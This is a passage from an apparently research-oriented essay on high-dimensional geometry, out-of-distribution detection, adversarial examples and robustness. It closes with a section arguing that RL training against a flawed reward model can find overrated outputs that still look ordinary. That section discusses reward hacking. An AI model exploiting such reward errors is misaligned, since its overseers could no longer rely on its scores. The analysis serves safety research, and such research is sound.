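A simpler rule would treat an input as familiar if the model gives it a high likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* how badly this can fail for images. They trained Glow, a model that computes the exact probability density of an image, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the density is higher. It was 3.46 bits per dimension for new photographs of animals and vehicles and 2.39 for photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so that difference makes the density of a house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher. Yet samples from such models look like the training photographs and never like house numbers.

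The effect ran in only one direction. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to images of animals and vehicles. The effect also appeared in two other types of model. One of them, PixelCNN, predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text token by token.

A year later, the same group suggested that the house numbers were like the all-heads sequence, high in density but outside the typical set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), they tested whether a batch of images had an average surprise close to that of the training data, and flagged batches that were too predictable or too surprising. With the Glow model trained on animals and vehicles, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten, and wrongly flagged about 1% of familiar batches. But the test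 could not separate two kinds of image with the same average surprise. For example, Glow trained on celebrities' faces gave almost identical likelihoods to faces and ordinary objects.

Researchers have since proposed several other explanations. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that likelihood favours simple images, and that correcting for complexity gives a good detector. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argued that the models fit the data badly, like a single bell curve fitted to points that avoid its centre. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) replied that a more general typicality test works well on the same models, so a bad likelihood ranking doesn't prove that a model has learned the distribution badly.

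*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) showed that even a perfect model wouldn't solve the problem. Density rises wherever a change of coordinates squeezes points together. The paper proves that such a change can give the points almost any ranking by density without losing information about them. This argument covers only continuous inputs. A token sequence has a probability, not a density, so changing coordinates can't change its rank, but the typicality problem remains, as the coin example shows.

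Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a region can have high density but negligible probability. In their three-dimensional example, a model puts 99.9% of its probability in a pancake one unit wide and a millionth of a unit thick, and the other 0.1% in a needle one unit long and a millionth of a unit thick. The density at the centre of the needle is 1,000 times higher than at the centre of the pancake, but only one sample in 1,000 comes from the needle. Simple images may occupy such a needle. Kamkari and colleagues therefore treat an image as familiar only if it has a high likelihood and the model's distribution extends in many directions around it. This method matched or beat the best detectors built on the same models. *Resultant* (2024) calls the paradox's underlying cause unresolved.

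### How many directions does text use?

The pancake and the needle both lie in three dimensions, but the pancake varies mainly in two and the needle in one. The intrinsic dimension of data is the number of independent directions in which they vary. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give very different results.

The participation ratio uses variances. If λᵢ is the variance of the data along the i-th principal direction, then

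PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the data have equal variance in 1,000 directions, PR is 1,000. If one direction has a variance of 1,000 and the other 999 each have a variance of 1, PR is only about 4, even though the data still vary in every direction.

For a Gaussian, the participation ratio (PR) also determines how thin the shell is. The squared distance from the centre has mean Σλᵢ and variance 2Σλᵢ², so its standard deviation is √(2/PR) times its mean. That is 4.5% of the mean when PR is 1,000 but 71% when PR is 4. If a few directions account for most of the variance, a model can therefore use thousands of coordinates without its activations forming a thin shell. The formula holds only for Gaussians, though. Klartag's mixture of two spheres has a participation ratio equal to the number of coordinates but no single shell.

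The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses distances. For each point, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and let μ = r₂/r₁. If the density is locally even, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/x of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, so

P(μ > x) = x^(−d).

Half the ratios are above 1.41 in two dimensions, above 1.035 in 20 and above 1.0007 in 1,000. The slope of a plot of −ln(1 − F) against ln μ estimates the dimension d, where F is the fraction of points with a ratio of at most μ. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) applies this method to a language model's hidden activations, after discarding the largest 10% of the ratios as possible outliers.

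Mabrok estimated the intrinsic dimension of hidden activations in six small models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and found it to be 1–3% of the number of coordinates. For a model with 768 coordinates, that would be about 8 to 23 dimensions. This is far from a standard Gaussian, whose intrinsic dimension equals its number of coordinates.

But the estimate depends heavily on which texts a researcher samples. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, cut each one off at a chosen word, and recorded Qwen3-8B's activations at that word. Nouns seemed to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. But when the researchers used 25 different words of each type, with 400 passages for each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

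The reason is that activations for the same word cluster together. Osman and colleagues used an estimator called GRIDE, which compares more distant neighbours than the nearest two, in this case the 64th and the 128th. Their original sample had only about 43 different prepositions, or about 230 passages for each, so most of a preposition's 128 nearest neighbours could be the same preposition in other contexts. It had more than 2,600 nouns, with fewer than four passages each, so nearly all of a noun's neighbours had to be other nouns. The estimator was therefore measuring variation within a word for prepositions and variation between words for nouns. Osman and colleagues derived that, with N passages and a neighbourhood of k, the switch begins at N/k different words, or 78 here. Measurements on eight models followed the predicted pattern.

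The clusters are strong evidence against the Gaussian picture, in which a point's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than the other points. Osman and colleagues also built a sample of 5,000 nouns that each occurred twice. In the early and middle layers, each occurrence's nearest neighbour among the other 9,999 was almost always the same noun's other occurrence. By the final layer, this was true of only about 20–40% of points in the most varied samples, still thousands of times more than chance.

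Absolute estimates of intrinsic dimension are less reliable. Osman and colleagues cite Schulte and Rügamer (2026), who found that common estimators don't track the true intrinsic dimension of a neural network's representations. An estimate of 20 is good evidence that a cloud of activations isn't a round Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, but it doesn't show that 20 coordinates are enough to describe the cloud.

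Language models' vectors are often anisotropic too, meaning they favour some directions over others. One common cause is an offset that all the vectors share. Suppose each vector is a standard Gaussian plus a fixed vector three times as long as the typical Gaussian part. The squared length of each vector is then about 10d and the inner product of any two is about 9d, so the cosine between them is about 0.9. The shared offset doesn't affect the distance between two vectors, which is still about √(2d), so the high cosine doesn't mean that two unrelated texts are nearly identical.

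Anisotropy can also vary with the kind of word. Osman and colleagues report a finding by Domenichelli and colleagues (2026) that nouns, verbs and other open word classes occupy more isotropic, higher-dimensional regions than closed classes such as prepositions. That study did not control for the number of different words, so the effect that reversed the comparison of dimensions might also distort this comparison between word classes.

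### Do token embeddings form a surface at all?

Intrinsic dimension makes most sense if the data lie on a manifold, a shape that looks flat up close, like the Earth's surface. Every part of a connected manifold has the same dimension. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the token embeddings of GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B lie on a manifold.

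Their test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a d-dimensional manifold, the count grows as r^d, so a plot of its logarithm against ln r is a straight line with slope d. For the token "#" in GPT2, the slope is about 53. A sudden change in the slope is evidence against a manifold with low curvature. Robinson and colleagues also tested for a fibre bundle, a more general structure in which the slope may fall but not rise as r grows. For the token "$", the slope changes at distances of 3.8 and 4.0 in a way that fits neither structure, though the evidence for that token didn't reach their strict threshold for significance.

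All four models had tokens that failed the manifold test at that threshold, and all but Pythia6.9B also had tokens that failed the fibre-bundle test. Many of these were word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. Llemma7B and Mistral7B use the same vocabulary but had different irregular tokens, so the irregularities must come at least partly from training. A sharp point and a very tight curve can both cause a failure, so a failed test doesn't show exactly what is wrong.

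Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable answers. They support this with a theorem that, under certain conditions on network dimensions and text length, irregularities in the embeddings persist into the output of almost any transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Mabrok accepts their result for the embedding table but argues that later layers organise the activations into a smooth, low-dimensional manifold. His curvature measurements are consistent with that. His low estimates of intrinsic dimension don't establish that the points form a manifold, because a nearest-neighbour estimator returns a number whether or not they do.

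For error maps, the irregular tokens matter more than what the shape is called. If the number of available directions jumps from one token to the next, steps of the same length can have very different effects in different places. A map with smooth coastlines hides this, because it suggests that a small step always has a small effect.

### Nearly everything is outside the hull

Another way to define unfamiliar inputs is as those that require extrapolation, as when a curve goes badly wrong beyond its data. On a graph, predicting between the training points is interpolation, and predicting beyond them is extrapolation. The usual generalisation to more dimensions counts a new point as interpolation if it lies within the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.

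*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that new data with more than about 100 dimensions almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows why. A new point is about 31.6 units from the centre. Along the line from the centre through that point, the positions of the training points follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, so even the furthest of a trillion would be only about 7 units out. A flat boundary perpendicular to the line, between 7 and 31.6 units out, therefore separates the new point from all the training points, which puts it outside the hull.

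Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, when points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the training set's convex hull will contain a new point only if the set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. That threshold is about 10¹³ points for d = 100 and 10⁶¹³ for d = 4,096.

A low intrinsic dimension doesn't reduce the number of points required. In one of their experiments, the data lay on a one-dimensional curve that wound through many dimensions, and the number still grew exponentially. It depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Learned representations didn't help much either. The researchers took 30 of the 512 coordinates that a trained image classifier computes, and tested whether new images fell inside the hull of the training images. The hull contained 14% of the handwritten digits, 1% of the images in the large ImageNet collection,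 and none of the small photographs of animals and vehicles. With ten coordinates, it contained at least 90% of each kind.

Two-dimensional plots can make a point look surrounded by others when it lies outside their convex hull. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to plot the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Each corner lies outside the hull of all the others, but in every plot some corners seemed to be surrounded.

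The test images came from the same source as the training images, and models classify such images very well, so falling outside the hull doesn't mean that a model will fail. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs both fall outside the hull, we can't use the hull to tell them apart. Balestriero and colleagues reach the same conclusion and reject the hull as a guide to how well a model generalises. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even when the distribution doesn't shift.

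How far an input lies outside the hull may be more useful to know than whether it lies outside at all. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that all the test images in its earlier experiments lay outside, but only to a limited extent. A fair comparison would measure how far each training example lies from the rest, since a new input is unusual only if it is further away than that.

*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that extrapolation can be stable even in infinitely many dimensions, for functions that depend unequally on their coordinates and for new inputs that aren't too far outside the familiar range. In one dimension, the error can shrink exponentially on familiar inputs as the approximation improves, but only as a power law under stable extrapolation. In infinitely many dimensions, the error follows a power law in both cases, so extrapolating slows the improvement relatively less.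 The theorem isn't about language models, but it counts against Howard's argument that curves which extrapolate wildly in two dimensions must also do so in more.

### What OOD can mean for a language model

Researchers usually measure how unfamiliar a text is by its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. Training data are rarely public, but *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) checked this measure with OLMo, a model whose training corpus is open. The perplexity of a statement correlated strongly with how often its short word sequences appeared in the corpus. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable guide to whether the wording of a text is familiar.

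Perplexity is a weaker guide to whether the model will respond well. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that it gets wrong. Perplexity is based on the average loss per token, which can hide such errors. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single token to which the model assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.009 nats to that average.

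*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) found that chat models gave much poorer answers when they had to avoid something as simple as commas or the word "the", though they could write full answers under the same rule in two passes. The perplexity of those full answers under the base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, was 1.15 times that of unrestricted answers for Llama and 1.51 times for Mistral. The paper concludes that the text was not out-of-distribution for these models and that the models had failed to plan. This is more convincing for Llama than for Mistral, where it is debatable because a factor of 1.51 per token adds up to 41 nats over 100 tokens.

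The example also shows that a chat model has more than one training distribution. Prose without commas may be common on the internet but very rare in the conversations used to train the model to be helpful. We therefore have to specify which distribution we mean when we call a request for such prose in or out of distribution.

A better score can't settle the matter on its own either. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, for almost any score that reduces an input to one number, different distributions can produce exactly the same scores. They also point out that a shift may be visible in a model's inputs but not in its activations, or the reverse. Their experiments use images and tables, but the proof also applies to text. Two inputs with the same perplexity can be unfamiliar in different ways, or one of them may be familiar.

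It is therefore most defensible to call a text OOD only with respect to a particular training set and a particular property, such as its language, its length or whether the model controls a bank account. Developers can often check this before they see the model's answer, by searching the training set for examples with that property. If a million training conversations include none in which the model controls a bank account, a request to manage one is OOD in that respect, however ordinary its wording. This approach avoids the circular reasoning of calling a text unfamiliar because the model failed on it, and it fits Herd's idea of judging inputs by the respects in which they differ from the training data. But it works only for properties that someone has thought to check, and the model may have learned to rely on others.

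## Are a model's errors far from normal inputs or close to them?

When inputs have many dimensions, a model can be right on almost every ordinary input and still have an error close to each of them. Image classifiers behave this way, and researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about why. An error map instead shows a model's failures far from the inputs it handles well. Two of the six beliefs come from this picture: that error grows smoothly with distance from the training data, and that failures lie far from normal inputs.

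### A chosen step and a random one

Suppose a model takes a standard Gaussian input x with 1,000 coordinates and computes the score ⟨w, x⟩, where w is a fixed vector of length 1. A step of length 3 in the direction of w raises the score by 3. A step of length 3 in a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, so it typically changes the score by only 3/√1,000, or about 0.095. A random step would typically have to be about 95 units long to change the score by 3.

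Suppose the model goes wrong whenever the score exceeds 5. The scores of random inputs follow a standard bell curve, so this happens about once in 3.5 million inputs, and someone who tested a million would have a 75% chance of seeing no errors. But a typical input has a score near 0, so it is only about 5 units from the nearest error, much closer than the 44.7 units between two typical inputs. If the weights in w are all equal, reaching that error changes each coordinate by just 0.16 standard deviations.

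Adding random noise to the inputs wouldn't reveal the errors either. The nearest error to an input with a score of 0 is at distance 5, but a random step of length 10 from that input has only about one chance in 10⁶⁴ of reaching an error.

With two coordinates instead of 1,000, the error rate and the distance of 5 stay the same, but two typical inputs are only about 1.8 units apart. The errors are then far outside the cloud of inputs, as they appear to be on an error map. Adding dimensions moves the inputs farther apart without changing the distance to an error, so that distance becomes small in comparison.

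A smoothly coloured map can't show how close a model's errors are to typical inputs. If we coloured each point by how often the model errs in its neighbourhood, every typical input would be the same green. We could instead draw a flat slice through a typical input, but if we chose the slice's two directions at random, the nearest error in the slice would usually be more than 100 units away.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, in a direction chosen to make a model get it wrong. Finding one takes feedback from the model. To train a network, developers calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the network's error. The LessWrong essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that the same calculation, applied to an image, shows how to change each pixel to make the error larger.

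### Why a small set of errors can be close to everything

In the linear example, all the errors lie on one side of the cloud. No other arrangement of the same share of errors would keep them further from typical inputs, because of the isoperimetric inequality. The best-known form of this inequality is that a ball has the smallest surface area of all shapes with a given volume. A related version uses the ε-expansion of a set, which is the set plus every point within a distance ε of it. Of all the sets that cover a given share of a sphere's surface, a round cap has the smallest ε-expansion.

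Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the errors form a cap around the north pole. A random point's height above the equator follows roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or 0.032. The top 1% of points therefore begins 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.074. The equator is about 0.074 from the edge of the cap, so half the sphere lies within that distance of an error. Doubling the distance to 0.148 reaches equally far below the equator, so 99% of the sphere lies within 0.148 of an error.

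About 99% of points lie within 0.15 of an error, although two random points are about 1.41 apart. Any other arrangement of errors with the same total size would put at least as many points within that distance. On a circle of the same radius, extending a 1% arc by 0.15 at each end covers less than 6% of the circumference.

This argument applies to any model whose errors cover more than a negligible share of the sphere, as long as the data are spread evenly over it.

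### Errors on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, tested the argument on data that meet the second condition exactly. Their points lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and a network has to decide which sphere a point is on. They proved that if a network's accuracy on the inner sphere is p, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

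Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. In 500 dimensions, raising this limit from 0.1 to 0.2 requires cutting the error rate from about 1 in 80 to about 1 in 260,000.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points. They then searched for errors by following the gradient while keeping each point on its own sphere. The errors they found were, on average, 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

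They also drew two-dimensional slices through the space. In a slice along random directions, the network's boundary was almost a perfect circle midway between the spheres. In a slice along two directions that the search had found, the network got the entire outer circle wrong. Both slices accurately depict the same network, whose error rate was below 1 in 10 million.

When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, though this doesn't prove there were none. They also trained 60 networks of three designs in 500 dimensions. When a network made enough errors to measure, they were about as far away as the theorem allows. This suggests that the nearby errors in this task don't come from a flaw in one kind of network.

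The simplest of the three designs shows how a network can be so accurate without having learned the task. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of 500 axes, and the network is always right if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, even though most of its coefficients were outside that range. The effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out on a random point, but not on a point chosen to lie along an axis whose coefficient is outside the range.

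With 50 million training points, the same network got every coefficient right and made no errors. The theorem therefore shows that a model with a modest error rate must have nearby errors, not that such errors are unavoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that would almost solve the task from a modest amount of data, even when inputs are changed in ways chosen to cause errors. The method relies on concentration of measure, which is also what makes the errors close. Two points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84, so the method can identify which sphere a point is on from its distances to a sample of others.

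### Do the theorems apply to real images?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for a space closer to that of images, the cube in which every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. They assume that the classifier gives every point in the cube a label, that it assigns no more than half the cube to the class in question, and that the density of images in that class never exceeds some number U. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

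1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives the result in this form, apart from a misprint corrected here. The result holds even for a classifier that is right everywhere in the cube, in which case the nearby point truly belongs to another class.

If the images of a class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and more than 99% of them would be within a distance of 1 of a point with another label. That is very close in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, where two random points are about 22.6 apart. But if a class took up only half the range of each pixel value, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, which is more than the distance between two random points.

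Real images are probably even more confined, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the smallest box that held each class in three image collections, with the box's sides along the directions in which the class varied. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average box had the volume of a cube with sides of 0.45 at a resolution of 32 × 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 × 96. These estimates are rough, because the researchers had to add many altered copies of each image to get enough data. Still, densities this high make the bound negative, so the theorem implies nothing about these images.

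Shafahi and colleagues had already found that the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a classifier is. Enlarging an image by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels adds dimensions, but they proved that it doesn't make the best possible classifier any easier to fool, relative to the size of the image. They also found that classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles with 3,072 dimensions, were far easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged handwritten digits with 3,136. They attribute this to the photographs' greater complexity, which spreads them over more of the cube.

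A more direct test is to measure how quickly a set of errors expands among real images. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for the arrangement of errors hardest to reach. They covered the densest clusters of images with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as errors, and counted how many new images lay within reach of those errors. They could then compare the result with the performance of a classifier trained to resist chosen changes.

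| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to each pixel, as a share of its range | 30% | 3% |
| Errors in the best arrangement found | 1.4% | 14.2% |
| Images within reach of those errors | 8.3% | 29.2% |
| Errors of the trained classifier on unaltered images | 1.2% | 12.7% |
| Errors of the trained classifier under attack | 10.7% | 53.0% |

Concentration could account for most of the classifier's failures under attack on digits, but it leaves a large share unexplained on photographs. That share may be even larger, because a better search might find an arrangement of errors that is harder to reach. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is "not the sole reason" for the weakness of existing classifiers. They don't show that any training method could produce a classifier whose errors are arranged so favourably. But their result weakens the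 case that geometry alone makes image classifiers vulnerable, and *From Approximation to Emergence* also considers concentration unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Useful patterns that people don't see

Another explanation starts from the data. The two Gaussian distributions described earlier, whose means differ by 0.1 standard deviations in each of 1,000 coordinates, can be treated as two classes. The best classifier adds up the coordinates and is right 94% of the time. Moving every coordinate of every input by 0.1 towards the other class reduces its accuracy to 6%. Better training could not fix this. The sum is the most informative feature of the input, but a small coordinated change to the coordinates can reverse which class it indicates.

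Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such a pattern a useful, non-robust feature. Let the correct label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f assign a number to each input, with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that it predicts the label better than chance. It is robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to every input:

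E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A network trained only for accuracy will use any feature that helps, whether or not people can see it.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made training images with labels that looked wrong. For example, they would change a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new network only on such images and tested it on normal ones. With randomly chosen labels, it classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. In a harder version, every class received the label of one particular other class, so a network that relied on visible features would get normal images wrong. The new network still classified 43.7% correctly, so the imperceptible changes must have carried real information about the classes.

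They also made training images that contained mainly the features a robust classifier uses. A network trained on these images was considerably harder to fool, even without adversarial training.

These experiments are strong evidence that useful patterns cause some adversarial examples, but Ilyas and colleagues don't rule out other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that if they are as useful as ordinary features, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them.

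Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasise the directions in which the data don't vary. If images lie near a surface with few dimensions, a classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just off it. Many directions lead off the surface, as in the earlier example of inputs that vary in only ten of 1,000 directions. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the spheres themselves.

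### How large is a network's idea of a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined everything a network would confidently call a cat, including images that look nothing like one. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all possible images x for which

p(c | x) > 0.9,

where p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to that class.

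To sample from this set, they began with an image of random noise and changed its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the log-probability of the class. After each step, they reset any pixel value outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. They stopped when the network's confidence passed 90%. They then estimated the dimension of the resulting collection of images with the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour method.

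For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 95% of normal images, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a single class, it was about 10, and the nearest-neighbour method gave about 20. With larger images, a standard network's manifolds had more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for the photographs. Results were much the same for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, even when the caption was a string of random letters. Most of the sampled images looked like noise to people.

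Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions comes close to every image, including pictures of other things. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which the manifold is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

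where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them.

This led them to predict that networks that are harder to fool would have manifolds with fewer dimensions, and that manifolds with fewer dimensions would be further from random images. They tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public ranking of robust classifiers. Both patterns appeared, although nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension. The squared distance was about 600 for the manifolds with the fewest dimensions and approached zero for those with the most. A smaller set of networks for larger images showed the same trends.

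Even the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, far above the 10 for real photographs. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, however, some samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. One of these networks failed on 29% of test images under a standard set of attacks, compared with 53% in Mahloujifar and colleagues' comparison, which used the same limit on changes to each pixel. This supports their view that better training could improve on the classifiers of the time.

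Short distances and high estimated dimensions aren't fully independent evidence. If a network becomes 90% confident after a small change to a noise image, the sample keeps nearly all of its original noise. Noise varies in every direction, so a short distance almost automatically produces a high estimated dimension. The evidence is also correlational, so it doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

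The measurements have other limits. The nearest-neighbour estimates for the manifolds are only lower bounds, because an accurate estimate would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. The 90% confidence threshold also suits ordinary networks better than robust ones. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident when they classify a normal image correctly, so their manifolds leave out many normal images of the class.

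A high-dimensional set can also be rare. In the linear example, only one input in 3.5 million scores above 5, but these inputs vary almost as freely as other inputs in 999 of the 1,000 directions, so their participation ratio is about 999. A set of errors can therefore extend in nearly every direction, come close to every input and still almost never turn up in random tests.

### Do more pixels make errors closer?

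Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested the effect of dimension. They took photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures, reduced each collection to four resolutions, and trained 192 networks with various designs and defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures as the resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400.

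The errors got farther away in straight-line distance. The change to each pixel was smaller, but the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total length of the step grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.7. However, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies that if the extra pixels had merely repeated existing ones, the change per pixel needed to cause an error in the best possible classifier would have stayed the same. The smaller change per pixel therefore shows that these networks became more fragile in a way that matters to a viewer, who notices changes to pixels rather than the total length of the step.

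Forcing a network to give one particular wrong answer took larger changes than causing any error at all, but the difference shrank as resolution increased. Concentration of measure would explain this, because in a cube with evenly spread data, a small region has to expand only a short distance to cover half the volume. A region with 1% of the volume has to expand by at most about 1.2 units. These images are far from evenly spread, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry and the data or the design of the networks.

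### Can training move the errors away?

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* connects this research to a 2018 disagreement about alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, expected that networks trained by gradient descent would always have "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical but that the network labels wrongly. He also expected that a powerful intelligence could find them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that a large enough network with enough data would become robust if its developers trained it on adversarial examples.

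The essay leans towards Christiano's view because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers on adversarial examples and then looked for larger changes to images that would still fool the classifiers. These changes were up to 30 in length, while two typical images in the collection were about 130 apart. The changes also altered what people thought was in the images when they saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of length 30 had no effect on people. So people share some of the classifiers' remaining weak points, and human categories can also be much closer together than tests with random changes suggest.

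One reader objected that this kind of training treats the symptoms. It also requires developers to specify which changes an adversary may make and what the right answer is afterwards. For images, they can assume that a picture of a dog still shows a dog after a tiny change to its pixels. Nobody has a comparable rule for judging how good a situation is. The objection is serious for alignment because the image results show only that training can make a network more robust when someone has supplied such a rule.

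### What carries over to text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. Salvatore and colleagues conjecture that for any next token, there are probably exponentially many gibberish sequences after which a language model would assign that token a very high probability, but they didn't measure this.

The arithmetic of chosen and random steps applies to a language model's final-layer activations, because inner products with them determine the next-token scores. With 4,096 coordinates, a chosen step changes a score as much as a typical random step 64 times as long. But users provide text, not activations, and there may be no text that produces the activation the chosen step leads to.

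For token sequences, we can count changed tokens instead of measuring length. Shafahi and colleagues also proved a bound for changes to a limited number of pixels, and its mathematics works for independent tokens as well. If a set of errors has probability μ, then the share of n-token sequences within k changes of an error is at least

1 − e^(−k²/n)/μ.

If a model errs on 1% of 1,000-token sequences, more than 99.5% of sequences are within 100 token changes of one it gets wrong. Two random sequences would differ in almost every position, so the errors are close by comparison.

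This bound is much weaker than the results for images. Changing a tenth of the words in a text is noticeable, and the tokens in real text depend on one another. The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, so we can't use the bound to work out how close an error is among texts that mean the same thing. That distance matters most for a chatbot's behaviour.

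Random changes may also reduce a model's accuracy more on text than on images. In tests by Suresh and colleagues, a few typos sharply lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy. Random testing may therefore find more of a language model's errors than the linear example suggests, though it could still miss errors that only a carefully chosen change would cause.

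## Must an optimiser leave familiar territory to exploit a flawed reward?

A search guided by feedback can quickly find errors that random tests almost never reveal. Training a model against a proxy reward is such a search, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reward model overrates some outputs, training will tend to find them. In a thousand dimensions, an optimiser can find an enormous error without producing outputs that look unusual. This contradicts one of the six beliefs, which is that overrated outputs must be far from ordinary ones, so an optimiser that stays close to ordinary outputs can't exploit them. That belief is roughly true in two dimensions.

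### The usual story

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a recent version of the usual account. A reward model learns from one distribution of prompts and responses. Training then shifts the responses of the policy (the model being trained), possibly towards outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. The reward model may be badly wrong about those outputs even if it is accurate on the data it learned from.

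This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, holds that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. He defends this slogan in a comment on the LessWrong post *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a proxy U′ is always within ε of the true utility U. Let x′ be the best outcome according to the proxy and x* the best according to U. Then

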